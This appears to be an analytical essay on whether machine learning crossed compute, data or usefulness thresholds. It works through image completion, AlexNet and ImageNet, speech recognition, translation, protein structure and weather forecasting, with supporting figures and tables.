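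Hays and Efros found their first experiments, with ten thousand pictures, "very discouraging", but saw "a qualitative leap in performance" with a million. When they tested the finished program on 51 pictures, 20 viewers took its results for real photographs 37% of the time, compared with 10% for an earlier method and 87% for genuine photographs. A later version built in Leiden had the same problem with small collections. LIACS's *Scene Completion* says that composites from ten thousand images were not credible enough, and that the odds of finding a suitable region are much better among several million.

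The odds are easy to write down. If a randomly chosen photograph has a probability p of fitting the hole, a collection of n photographs contains at least one that fits with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n, or approximately 1 − e^(−pn).

If one photograph in 300,000 fits, the chance of success is 3% with ten thousand photographs, 28% with a hundred thousand and 96% with a million. Whatever fraction of photographs fits, the chance rises from 10% to 90% as the collection grows about 22-fold. That is a performance threshold in data, though a fairly wide one. It looked abrupt because a team can download a hundred times more pictures within months, and because Hays and Efros reported on two sizes a hundredfold apart and gave no score for the sizes in between.

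Average success climbs much more gradually when some pictures are easier to match than others, because each hole then has its own threshold. Suppose that for a third of the holes, one photograph in 10,000 fits, for another third, one in 300,000, and for the rest, one in 10 million. Average success is then 22% with ten thousand photographs, 43% with a hundred thousand and 69% with a million.

Later evidence seems to fit this gradual version better. In his thesis, *Large Scale Scene Matching for Graphics and Vision*, Hays (2009) used a similar search to guess where a photograph was taken, with collections ranging from 90 pictures to 6.3 million. The smallest collection did no better than chance and the largest did 16 times better, a modest gain from a 70,000-fold increase. Hays also discusses "Tiny Images", another group's study of 80 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. Hays and Efros had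 cited that group's work as showing an effect similar to their own leap, but in the thesis Hays calls the rate of improvement "not promising", because in many cases each equal step in performance required multiplying the size of the collection. He suspects that the pictures were too small to show texture, in which case the result may not apply to larger pictures.

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) generalised the photo-repair result in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, writing that in many cases "there appears to be a threshold of sufficient data". Although the number of possible sentences or pictures is practically unlimited, people care about only a finite number of distinctions. For many tasks, they argued, a billion or so examples cover nearly everything a program will meet, so it can memorise them and do without general rules. As evidence, they cited the translation systems of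 the time, which were mostly huge tables of memorised phrases.

Their evidence for a threshold is thin, because their only example is a comparison of the photo-repair program at two collection sizes. Their article also gives a reason to doubt that a collection ever covers every case. They warn against throwing away rare events, because much web data consists of events that are rare individually but common collectively. If so, new cases keep turning up however large the collection is. Banko and Brill found this at a billion words of training text. When they examined a sample of one program's remaining mistakes, they attributed 57% to informative words that the training text had not contained. The program only had to choose between two or three words, which is about as narrow as a language task can be.

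Halevy and colleagues are more convincing about which data is useful. They argue that speech recognition and translation succeeded because people routinely transcribe and translate, so many examples with correct answers already exist. Most other language tasks need paid annotators. Banko and Brill estimated that labelling a billion words with their parts of speech would cost $15 million if people checked every word. They also tried adding text without human labelling whenever ten classifiers agreed on the answer. The error rate for choosing between "then" and "than" fell from 3.8% to 2.9% with 100 million words, but rose to 4.1% with 500 million.

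Data coverage is weak evidence for a threshold in storage, because disks to hold the 396 gigabytes of photographs would have cost only about $4,000 even in 2000.

### Tasks with many steps

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. A 20-step task succeeds 12% of the time when each step succeeds 90% of the time, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%. Raising each step's success rate by nine percentage points, from 90% to 99%, therefore turns a system that usually fails into one that usually works.

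The effect is clearest when the error falls at a steady rate. If the error per step halves repeatedly, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, success at the 20-step task rises from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. Suppose each halving takes ten times as much compute. The rise from 12% to 60% takes two halvings, or about 11 years if compute doubles every 20 months, as it did before 2010. At the later rate of a doubling every 5.7 months, it takes just over three years. The same improvement could look like slow progress in the earlier period and a breakthrough in the later one.

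Whether the system is worth using depends on how much time a failure wastes. If a task takes a person an hour, checking the system's work takes 15 minutes, and the person must redo any failed task by hand, the system saves time only when it succeeds on more than a quarter of attempts. For a task with 20 steps that must all succeed, each step must then succeed about 93% of the time. At 90% per step, the user loses about 8 minutes per task on average. At 95% the user gains about 6.5 minutes, and at 99% about 34. A small improvement in the reliability of each step can therefore make the system worth using, so demand can appear suddenly even though the technology has improved smoothly.

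Storage has also crossed this kind of threshold. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) gives the example of storage growing until a pocket device could hold a person's entire music collection. It also says that exponential growth makes things feasible "first technically and then economically", and that this happened for machine learning around 2012. A method can work in a laboratory for years before it is cheap or reliable enough to sell.

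The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system can't recover from them, and both assumptions are often wrong. If a system notices and repairs half of its mistakes, an error rate of 10% per step becomes 5%, and success over 20 steps triples from 12% to 36%. A system that learns to check its own work can therefore make a large gain with no other improvement. When researchers report only whole tasks completed, the effect is easy to mistake for a performance threshold, which is one of the issues in the dispute over "emergent abilities" in language models.

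### Telling the explanations apart

The step-by-step explanation is probably the easiest to check, because researchers can score each step separately. If it is right, accuracy per step should rise smoothly while whole-task success rises sharply, and short tasks should become practical before long ones. A sharp rise in accuracy per step would suggest a different explanation. The step-by-step explanation is also unlikely to account for gains in digit recognition, where the system gives a single answer for each digit and researchers already score each answer.

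If data coverage explains the gain, each picture should go from failure to success when a close match enters the collection, and removing the closest matches should bring the failure back. Extra computing time with the same pictures should help little. To test for a common threshold, researchers would also need results for many collection sizes between ten thousand and a million. If success rises by the same amount with each doubling, there is no common threshold, even if individual pictures switch suddenly from failure to success.

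Researchers can test for crossing curves by training both methods at several sizes, including sizes at which the learned method loses. The curves should have different slopes and meet before the date of the apparent breakthrough. If groups had been trying the learned method at the largest size they could afford all along and the best score still jumped, crossing curves could not explain the jump.

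Waiting time and neglect are harder to separate, since in both cases someone tries a method late and finds that it works well. They differ in whether the attempt was feasible earlier, so it helps to estimate how long the successful run would have taken in previous years and how much it would have cost. For the digits, the evidence is mixed. The record would have taken six months on an ordinary processor in 2010, which is a strong reason not to have tried. But Cireşan and colleagues also report that networks with up to 12 million weights got below 1% error in under two hours on the graphics card. That is about three days on the ordinary processor, or roughly two months on one from the late 1990s. An error just below 1% was no record in 2010, when a network with a single hidden layer had already reached 0.70%, but it would have shown that plain training worked on large, deep networks. The team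 suggests that one reason nobody had published such an attempt is that deep networks did not, at first glance, seem to work any better than shallow ones.

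## What made image recognition improve so sharply in 2012?

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an annual image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry and 25.8% for the previous year's winner. People who say that neural networks suddenly began to work are often thinking of this result. It is also a good test case because the organisers published every team's score and the winners measured what several parts of their system contributed.

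### Building ImageNet

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton University in 2007. Li had earlier built a collection of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories and found that programs did better when trained on larger and more varied collections. She wanted ImageNet to have pictures of every kind of object that people commonly encounter, and took about 22,000 nouns for countable things from WordNet, a database of English words.

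Many of Li's colleagues doubted that the learning programs of the time would benefit from so many pictures. A mentor told her that she had "taken this idea way too far", according to Understanding AI. Labelling was also a problem. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the pictures. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years.

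*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team collected and labelled the pictures. The team searched for each category on several image search engines, in English and in translation. Workers then marked the pictures that showed the object. People disagree more about whether a picture shows a Burmese cat than about whether it shows a cat, so at least ten workers voted on a first sample from each category, and a program used their votes to set how much agreement the remaining pictures needed. The organisers later checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures and found five wrong labels. The full collection reached 14 million pictures.

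As with earlier picture collections, storage was a minor cost. The contest's 1.2 million training pictures fill about 240 gigabytes uncompressed at the size AlexNet used, 256 by 256 pixels. Disks to hold that much cost roughly $2,400 even in 2000.

### The contest

The contest started in 2010 and used 1,000 of the categories. Each picture had one correct label but might show several objects, so a program could give five answers. The top-5 error is the share of test pictures whose correct label is not among the five answers. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%.

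| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Cut from previous year | Type of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | Neural network (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | Neural networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | Neural networks |

The first two winners described each picture with formulas that experts had designed to capture edges and textures, then used a fairly simple learning program to sort the descriptions into categories. After the small gain of 2011, Li herself began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

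AlexNet's lead was too large to be luck with the test pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues put its error between 16.0% and 16.8% with 99.9% confidence, and the runner-up's between 25.7% and 26.7%. The organisers had replaced 321 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, which makes comparisons between years less exact. These changes can't explain the lead, because AlexNet also did better on the 2010 pictures, with an error of 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best result anyone had published since.

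### What was old and what was new in AlexNet

AlexNet is a convolutional network. Each unit in its early layers takes input from only a small patch of the picture, and the network applies the same weights to every patch. It therefore needs far fewer weights, and it can detect a feature anywhere in the picture after learning to detect it in one corner. Banks were already using Yann LeCun's convolutional networks to read cheques by the mid-1990s. A network he described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

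*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for video games. The network went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates the training compute at 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At the cards' peak speed, that would have taken about two and a half days, so the program ran at a little under half of peak speed.

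The network's size was limited by the 3 gigabytes of memory on each graphics card. The weights take up only about 240 megabytes, but training also has to store the corrections to those weights and the output of every layer for a batch of 128 pictures. The network did not fit on one card, so the team split its units evenly between two and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the network's size was limited by memory and by how much training time they would tolerate, and that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". The winning error rate did fall to 6.7% within two years, but the later winners also changed the design, so this doesn't show that waiting would have been enough.

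One of the two recent ingredients was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed formula to the sum, x. Most earlier networks used an S-shaped curve such as tanh(x), which is nearly flat for large positive or negative sums. On the flat parts, changing a weight hardly changes the output, so training adjusts the weights only slightly and learning is slow. A ReLU outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so it never flattens out for positive sums. In a test with a small four-layer network, ReLUs reached the same training error six times faster than tanh units. With compute doubling every 20 months, a sixfold gain equals a little over four years of growth. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLUs.

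The network also used dropout, which Hinton's group had introduced that year. For each training picture, the program switches off a random half of the units in two of the last layers, so that no unit can depend on particular others. This reduces overfitting, in which a network fits its training pictures closely but does badly on new ones. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, so in effect the team used extra computing power to make up for having too few pictures. They also trained on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. Without these copies, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks.

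Several smaller choices also helped, according to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The winning entry averaged the answers of five networks, and one network alone had an error of 18.2%. The error fell by 1.3 percentage points from averaging over ten versions of each test picture, by 1.2 from adjusting the brightness of the units' outputs, and by 0.3 from overlapping the regions that the network summarises. Using two graphics cards instead of one, with twice as many units in most of the convolutional layers, lowered it by 1.2. If these effects simply add up, a single network on one card without these refinements would have had an error of about 22%, still four points better than the runner-up. The team did not report comparable figures for dropout, or for tanh units with enough extra training time, so the importance of the two main new ideas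 is less certain.

### Earlier wins with graphics cards

Convolutional networks had won contests with the help of graphics cards before AlexNet did. Between May 2011 and September 2012, networks from IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, won four image competitions. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported results from the institute's networks in February 2012, seven months before AlexNet's win. The networks cut the lowest error from 18.5% to 11.2% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, and from 10.0% to 6.5% on handwritten Chinese characters. On traffic signs, they made half as many mistakes as people did.

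These are error reductions of 39% for CIFAR-10 and 35% for the Chinese characters, about the same as AlexNet's 37% reduction relative to the runner-up. But the CIFAR-10 result depended more on averaging the predictions of several networks. Individually, the networks in the best set had a mean error of 15.9%, only 14% below the old record, whereas a single AlexNet's error was 31% below the runner-up's.

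The IDSIA networks used tanh units, and the first paper on dropout had not yet appeared. Their training set was also much smaller than ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, though the team enlarged this set by shifting, scaling and rotating them. So, at least on small images, networks could beat older methods by a wide margin without a million photographs or AlexNet's two recent ideas, rectified linear units and dropout.

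Fast hardware seems to have been necessary. The data set of Chinese characters had about 940,000 training examples, and training one network on it took a few days with a graphics card. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that it would have taken more than a year without one. They calculate that an ordinary computer in 2011 was more than 60,000 times faster than one from the early 1990s, and that a graphics card added another factor of 50 to 100. Multiplied together, these give a speedup of 3 to 6 million times, the same order of magnitude as Dean's millionfold estimate.

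The turning point in method therefore came somewhat before 2012, and the main change in 2012 was in other people's opinion of neural networks. Vision researchers had been so sceptical that, according to the 2017 reprint, their leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks. AlexNet beat specialists in older methods in a contest to sort ordinary photographs into a thousand categories. The next year's contest drew 24 teams, most of them using convolutional networks, compared with 21 teams in the first three years combined. Google paid $44 million for the company that AlexNet's three creators had set up.

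### How large was the jump?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has expressed the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates a discontinuity by dividing the progress since the last data point by the earlier progress per year, then subtracting the years that passed. If a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

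How far AlexNet was ahead of the earlier trend depends on the scale used to measure error. The raw error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, a 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, so AlexNet was about 3 years ahead. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* repeats the calculation for the logarithm of the error and for its inverse.

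| Measure | Change 2010–2011 | Change 2011–2012 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| 1 ÷ error in percent | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6 years |

AI Impacts considers the last two measures more plausible, since cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The group calls a discontinuity substantial if it represents at least ten years of earlier progress, and none of the three figures reaches that level. AlexNet was one of about 21 case studies in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which mostly covered technologies that seemed likely to have improved abruptly. Of the 38 trends in those studies, 20 contained at least one substantial discontinuity. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of earlier progress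 in the energy released per unit of weight.

This is weak evidence that the jump was small, because the earlier trend has only two points. A line always fits two points, so they don't show whether the trend was straight or how much it varied from year to year. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". If the 2010 winner had not entered, that year's best error would have been the runner-up's 33.6%, and the same method would give a discontinuity of between 0.2 and 1.5 years. If the winner had done slightly better, with an error of 27%, the discontinuity would be 7, 9 or 12 years.

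The ten-year cut-off is also a poor test here because, measured by raw error, even a perfect score in 2012 would have counted as a discontinuity of only 9.8 years.

The winning error fell by 29% in 2013 and by 43% in 2014, the latter a larger relative cut than AlexNet's. AlexNet therefore looks more like the start of a faster trend than an isolated leap. The crossing-curves model predicts roughly this pattern when researchers adopt the better method a few years late. The growing number of teams probably also contributed to the faster trend.

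### Which threshold did image recognition cross?

The evidence fits a feasibility threshold best. Dive into Deep Learning says that training AlexNet on an ordinary processor would have taken "well over a month". Peak processor and graphics card speeds suggest about three months, and the 50- to 100-fold speed-up that Cireşan and colleagues report for a graphics card suggests one and a half to three years. The estimates in years are longer because they assume simple code that doesn't use all of a processor's cores. On a processor from the late 1990s, at least twenty times slower, the same code would have needed 30 years or more, which is too slow for anyone to have developed the network by trial and error.

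Large collections of labelled pictures also arrived late. In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint, AlexNet's creators call Li's collection, ImageNet, "the essential missing ingredient". Cheaper storage did little to make ImageNet possible, so their judgment counts against the claim that only computing power and storage were missing. I don't think it settles the matter, because the IDSIA networks made comparable gains on much smaller collections. Graphics cards are the clearest thing the two successes have in common, and earlier convolutional networks lacked them.

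There is no sign of a performance threshold. Halving the number of units in most convolutional layers raised the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. Adding a layer and training first on all 15 million ImageNet pictures lowered a single network's error rate from 18.2% to 16.6%. Both changes are modest, as one would expect if performance improved smoothly with scale, although the comparisons cover only about a twofold range in width and a tenfold range in data.

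The evidence that image recognition crossed a threshold of usefulness in 2012 is suggestive at best. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error of 19% for five people who took the contest's test without special training. AlexNet was the first entry to beat that. But the five people's error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, so the 2011 winner was already about level with the worst of them, and matching an amateur at naming dog breeds doesn't make a system worth paying for. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu deployed such networks widely in the following years, but by then the error was much lower.

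To test whether hardware determined when image recognition improved, one could fix the training time at, say, six days and find the best network that a laboratory's machine could have trained in each year from 2000 to 2012. The time has to be fixed because older hardware running the same arithmetic as AlexNet would eventually produce essentially the same network. The experiment would also have to use the methods of 2012, since later ones reach AlexNet's score with much less compute. If the error first dropped below 26% in about 2010, hardware determined the timing. If a machine from 2005 was good enough, the delay came from missing data, missing ideas or neglect.

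To test the role of ImageNet, researchers could train both AlexNet and the 2011 winner on 12, 120 and 1,200 pictures per category. Researchers using Li's earlier collection commonly trained on 15 to 30. If AlexNet lost with so few pictures and won only with many more, the field had needed something like ImageNet. If it won at every size, faster hardware or better training methods would have been enough. Repeating the runs with tanh units and without dropout would separate the effect of hardware from that of training methods, if the tanh networks were trained for about six times as long.

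## Did other applied fields follow the same pattern?

If image recognition had been held back by the price of computing, other fields should have improved at different dates, each when it had enough compute and data for its own task. A field that had enough of both for years without improving would count against the argument, as would one that improved sharply with little compute. Speech recognition, machine translation, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting are a reasonable test because a neural network overtook a well-developed older method in each field between 2009 and 2023.

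### Speech recognition

For decades, most speech recognisers combined a hidden Markov model, which represented the order of sounds, with a Gaussian mixture model, which scored how well each short slice of a recording fitted each possible sound. The neural networks that began to succeed in 2009 replaced only the Gaussian mixture model.

In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) tested a deep neural network on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls. It got 18.5% of words wrong, compared with 27.4% for the older method. This reduction of about a third was close to the one AlexNet achieved a year later.

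Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, compared neural networks with older systems on five large tasks. The networks cut the error by 16% with 24 hours of training speech, 7% with 50 hours, 33% with 309 hours (Switchboard), 9% with 1,400 hours and 23% with 5,870 hours. There is no sign that the networks needed a certain amount of data to beat the older systems, but the evidence is rough because the tasks differ in difficulty. On Switchboard, the network trained on 309 hours also matched an older system trained on 2,000 hours.

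The Switchboard recordings date from the early 1990s. At telephone quality, 309 hours of them fill about 9 gigabytes, which cost roughly $90 to store in 2000, so neither data nor storage can explain why the gain came in 2011.

Computing explains it better. A recogniser of this kind cuts each second of speech into 100 slices, so 309 hours contain about 110 million. The Switchboard network had 45 million weights, and at six operations per weight for each slice, one pass through the data takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Ten passes would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about half of AlexNet's total. The hardware's speed can be estimated from a similar network at Google. *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, by Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, reports that one pass over 5,780 hours of speech took 321 hours on one graphics card, which works out at about 0.45 trillion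 operations a second. At that speed, ten passes through Switchboard take eight days. Hinton and colleagues put graphics cards at 10 to 100 times the speed of ordinary processors, so an ordinary processor would have needed between eleven weeks and two years. A processor from the late 1990s would have needed at least four years.

Cheaper computers helped the Gaussian method before they helped neural networks. The Gaussian method had already beaten neural networks once. According to Jaitly and colleagues, one reason was that it needed less computing and was easy to spread over many machines, so researchers could train large models on large data sets.

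Faster hardware would not have been enough with the old design. Hinton and colleagues report that a network with a single hidden layer and 44 million weights had an error of 29.4% on Switchboard, worse than the Gaussian system. The error fell to 25.7% when the network also received the neighbouring slices of sound, and to 19.6% with a similar number of weights arranged in seven hidden layers. All three networks need roughly the same compute per example. Pretraining, which sets the starting weights layer by layer and had revived interest in deep networks, improved the Switchboard result by less than one percentage point.

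Speech recognition kept improving after the early networks, which got 16.1% of words wrong on one part of the Switchboard test. Microsoft reported 5.9% on the same part in 2016, about level with professional transcribers. Much of the recent work concerns languages with few recordings, and in November 2025 Meta released recognisers for more than 1,600 languages.

### Machine translation

Google's translation service used to assemble sentences from a huge table of memorised phrases. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the neural network that replaced it. One half of the network turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and the other half produces the translation one fragment of a word at a time.

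They report about 60% fewer translation errors. Bilingual raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and the percentage is how much of the gap between the old system's scores and human translators' scores the new system closed. From English to Spanish, for example, the old system scored 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50, so the new system closed 87% of the gap. From English to Chinese it closed 58%. The test used 500 isolated sentences for each language pair, and the raters gave even human translations only about 5 points, so the results are weak evidence of how well the system translates long or difficult documents.

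Users saw a sudden improvement because Google replaced one system with another, but published results show more gradual progress. BLEU, the usual automatic score, measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. On a public English–French benchmark, the phrase-based method scored 37.0. Wu and colleagues list earlier neural networks at 31.5, 33.1 and 37.7, and their own at 38.95. The first neural system to beat the phrase-based method did so by less than a point, which is what one would expect if neural translation improved gradually until it overtook the older method.

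In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) measured such a crossing directly. They trained both kinds of system to translate from English to Spanish on 11 amounts of text, each double the last.

| Words of training text | BLEU, phrase-based | BLEU, neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The curves cross at about 15 million words. With the smallest collection, the neural system produced fluent Spanish that was unrelated to the English, and its translations became respectable only at about 6 million words. Its score rose by about 4 points with each doubling of the text up to 24 million words, and by 1.4 points per doubling after that. Of the four fields, translation comes closest to showing a performance threshold in data, though the rise is spread over a 60-fold increase in text.

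Translated text was available well before 2016. By 2005 researchers had collected about 30 million words in each of 11 languages from the proceedings of the European Parliament, twice the amount at the crossing point. But that crossing point was measured with 2017 software, and earlier networks may have needed more text. Storing the text was easy, since even 386 million words in two languages take up only about 5 gigabytes.

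Google's internal text collections were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones, but the extra text seems to have mattered little for this comparison. In English-to-French translation, the network closed 64% of the gap to human translators on Google's own data, and a combination of eight networks closed 62% on the public data.

Computing power was a tighter limit. Training on the public English–French text took about six days on 96 Nvidia K80 graphics cards. At a sustained 2.8 trillion operations a second per card, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 200 times as much as AlexNet's training. Trained neural systems had also been too slow for a public service. Wu and colleagues stored the weights less precisely and ran the network on Google's own chips, called TPUs. It then translated a test set in 384 seconds, compared with 1,322 on ordinary processors, which made it fast enough as well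 as accurate enough to be useful.

Specialised translation networks have since lost ground to general-purpose language models, which by 2024 were taking most of the top places in the field's annual contest. In December 2025 Google began using its Gemini models in its translation service.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, tests programs that predict these shapes, using proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match.

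For about a decade, the best median score on the hardest proteins stayed around 40. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median across all proteins in the 2020 contest was 92, and scientists consider about 90 comparable to laboratory measurement. This gain was the most abrupt of the four, and it crossed a clear threshold of usefulness.

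AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. It also used databases of protein sequences, which show how related proteins vary between species. Together the files take up a few terabytes. Disks to hold them would have cost a few hundred dollars in 2010, far less than the laboratory work to determine the structures.

The archive had been growing for decades, and AlphaFold 2 may not have needed all of it. OpenFold's developers retrained their open copy of the program on much smaller samples and found that it still generalised well. When trained on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, it lost little accuracy. The archive had passed 10,000 structures around 2000, although the sequence databases were much smaller then.

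DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, which at peak speed comes to roughly 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. That was modest by 2020 standards. DeepMind had used more than ten times as much, by outside estimates, to train AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. It therefore had enough computing power to train AlphaFold 2 before it had developed the method.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. These problems are harder, and errors are still common. A public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

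### Weather forecasting

Conventional forecasting divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations of physics to calculate how each affects its neighbours. Smaller boxes give better forecasts but need much more computing. Halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much, and repeating the forecast from slightly different starting conditions can multiply the computing needed by another 50 to 100, according to Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*.

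DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) learned from past weather to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, and it repeats that step to forecast up to ten days ahead. In DeepMind's tests, it was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. Training took about four weeks on 32 TPUs, or at most 2 × 10²² FLOP, and a ten-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of these chips.

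Of the four fields, weather forecasting is the one where a lack of storage is most likely to have held machine learning back. GraphCast was trained on 39 years of ERA5, the European centre's reconstruction of past weather from old observations and a physics model. The training data contain 227 numbers for each of about a million points on the globe, four times a day, and fill around 54 terabytes. Disks for that would have cost about $540,000 in 2000 and $5,400 in 2010. ERA5 became available only in the late 2010s, a few years before the first networks that could compete with physics-based forecasts. Computing power also mattered indirectly, because the centre had to run its physics model through decades of weather to produce ERA5.

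The European centre put its own neural network, AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025. It reported that AIFS performed up to 20% better than its physics-based model on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The US weather service followed in December 2025 with a system based on GraphCast. Both services still run their physics models, which also supply the networks' starting conditions.

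### The four fields compared

| Field | First large gain | Size of gain | Training compute | Stored archive | Position in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 2011 | Word error 27.4% to 18.5% | About 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 309 hours of calls, 9 GB | Near human level on standard tests; spreading to rarer languages |
| Translation | 2016 | About 60% of the gap to human translators | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 36 million sentence pairs; far more inside Google | General language models replacing specialised systems |
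| Proteins | 2020 | Hardest proteins, 59 to 87 points | Up to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 170,000 structures, plus sequences | Single proteins mostly solved; binding harder |
| Weather | 2023 | Better on 90% of 1,380 measures | Up to 2 × 10²² FLOP | 39 years of weather, 54 TB | In daily use beside physics models |

The later a field improved, the more compute its successful system used, which fits the threshold argument. But the last of the four systems used roughly 70,000 times as much compute as the first, so there was no single amount at which machine learning began to work. Dean dates the arrival of sufficient computing power to about 2008 and lists speech, translation and weather among the fields that gained, but for weather that date is 15 years too early.

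But the table lists the compute each team used, which may be far more than the task required. Researchers tend to use as much as they can get, so later successes would have used more compute even if every field had needed the same amount. Finding the minimum would require training smaller and smaller versions of each system until they no longer beat the older method.

Computing seems to have become less of a constraint over time, judging by the largest training runs of each period. In 2011, a graphics card had only recently made networks of the size used for Switchboard practical. By 2023, the largest language models used about a thousand times as much compute as GraphCast, by outside estimates. Weather researchers at universities could not have afforded runs that large, but large companies could have trained something like GraphCast years earlier if they had had the archive and the method.

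### Compute and performance in five fields

Thompson and colleagues took a more statistical approach. They collected records of performance and computing power for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, some of them going back to the 1950s. For each field they fitted a straight line,

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power),

where b is the gain from a tenfold increase.

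The measures of performance and computing power differ between fields. For chess and Go, performance is the Elo rating, which predicts the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. Computing power is positions examined per second in chess and operations per second in Go. For weather, performance is the average error in predicted temperature, and computing power is the capacity of the US weather service's computers. For oil, performance is the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that found oil or gas, adjusted to remove a downward trend as the easy sites ran out.

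As a check, they repeated the analysis on changes from one data point to the next. The last two columns give those results.

| Field | Data points | Gain per tenfold compute | Variation explained | Gain, using changes | Variation explained, using changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 88% | 93 Elo | 3% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo | 49% | 209 Elo | 24% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F | 94% | 0.21°F | 37% |
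| Weather, 7 days ahead | 18 | 0.30°F | 73% | 0.17°F | 3% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 7.5 points | 95% |
| Oil (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 percentage points | 18% |

Computing power accounts for between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, and exponential growth in computing power produces roughly linear gains. For example, the error of three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Over that time, computing power grew by 51% a year, which amounts to about eight tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase cut the error by a third of a degree, the total reduction would be about 2.7°F, close to the actual drop of 2.8°F.

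On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, a threshold would appear as a step or a sudden steepening of the line. A straight line has neither, so no level of compute is special. The only thresholds on it are performance levels that people choose, such as the rating of the world chess champion.

Crossing such a threshold can still take only a few years. A program rated 242 points below the champion would score about 20% against him on average, and one rated 242 points above him about 80%. Moving from the lower rating to the higher one takes a hundredfold increase in computing power, which would take 14 years in chess and 7 in Go at the rates Thompson and colleagues measured. The programs' ratings rose steadily throughout, but anyone who followed only the matches against champions would have seen them lose for decades and then win permanently.

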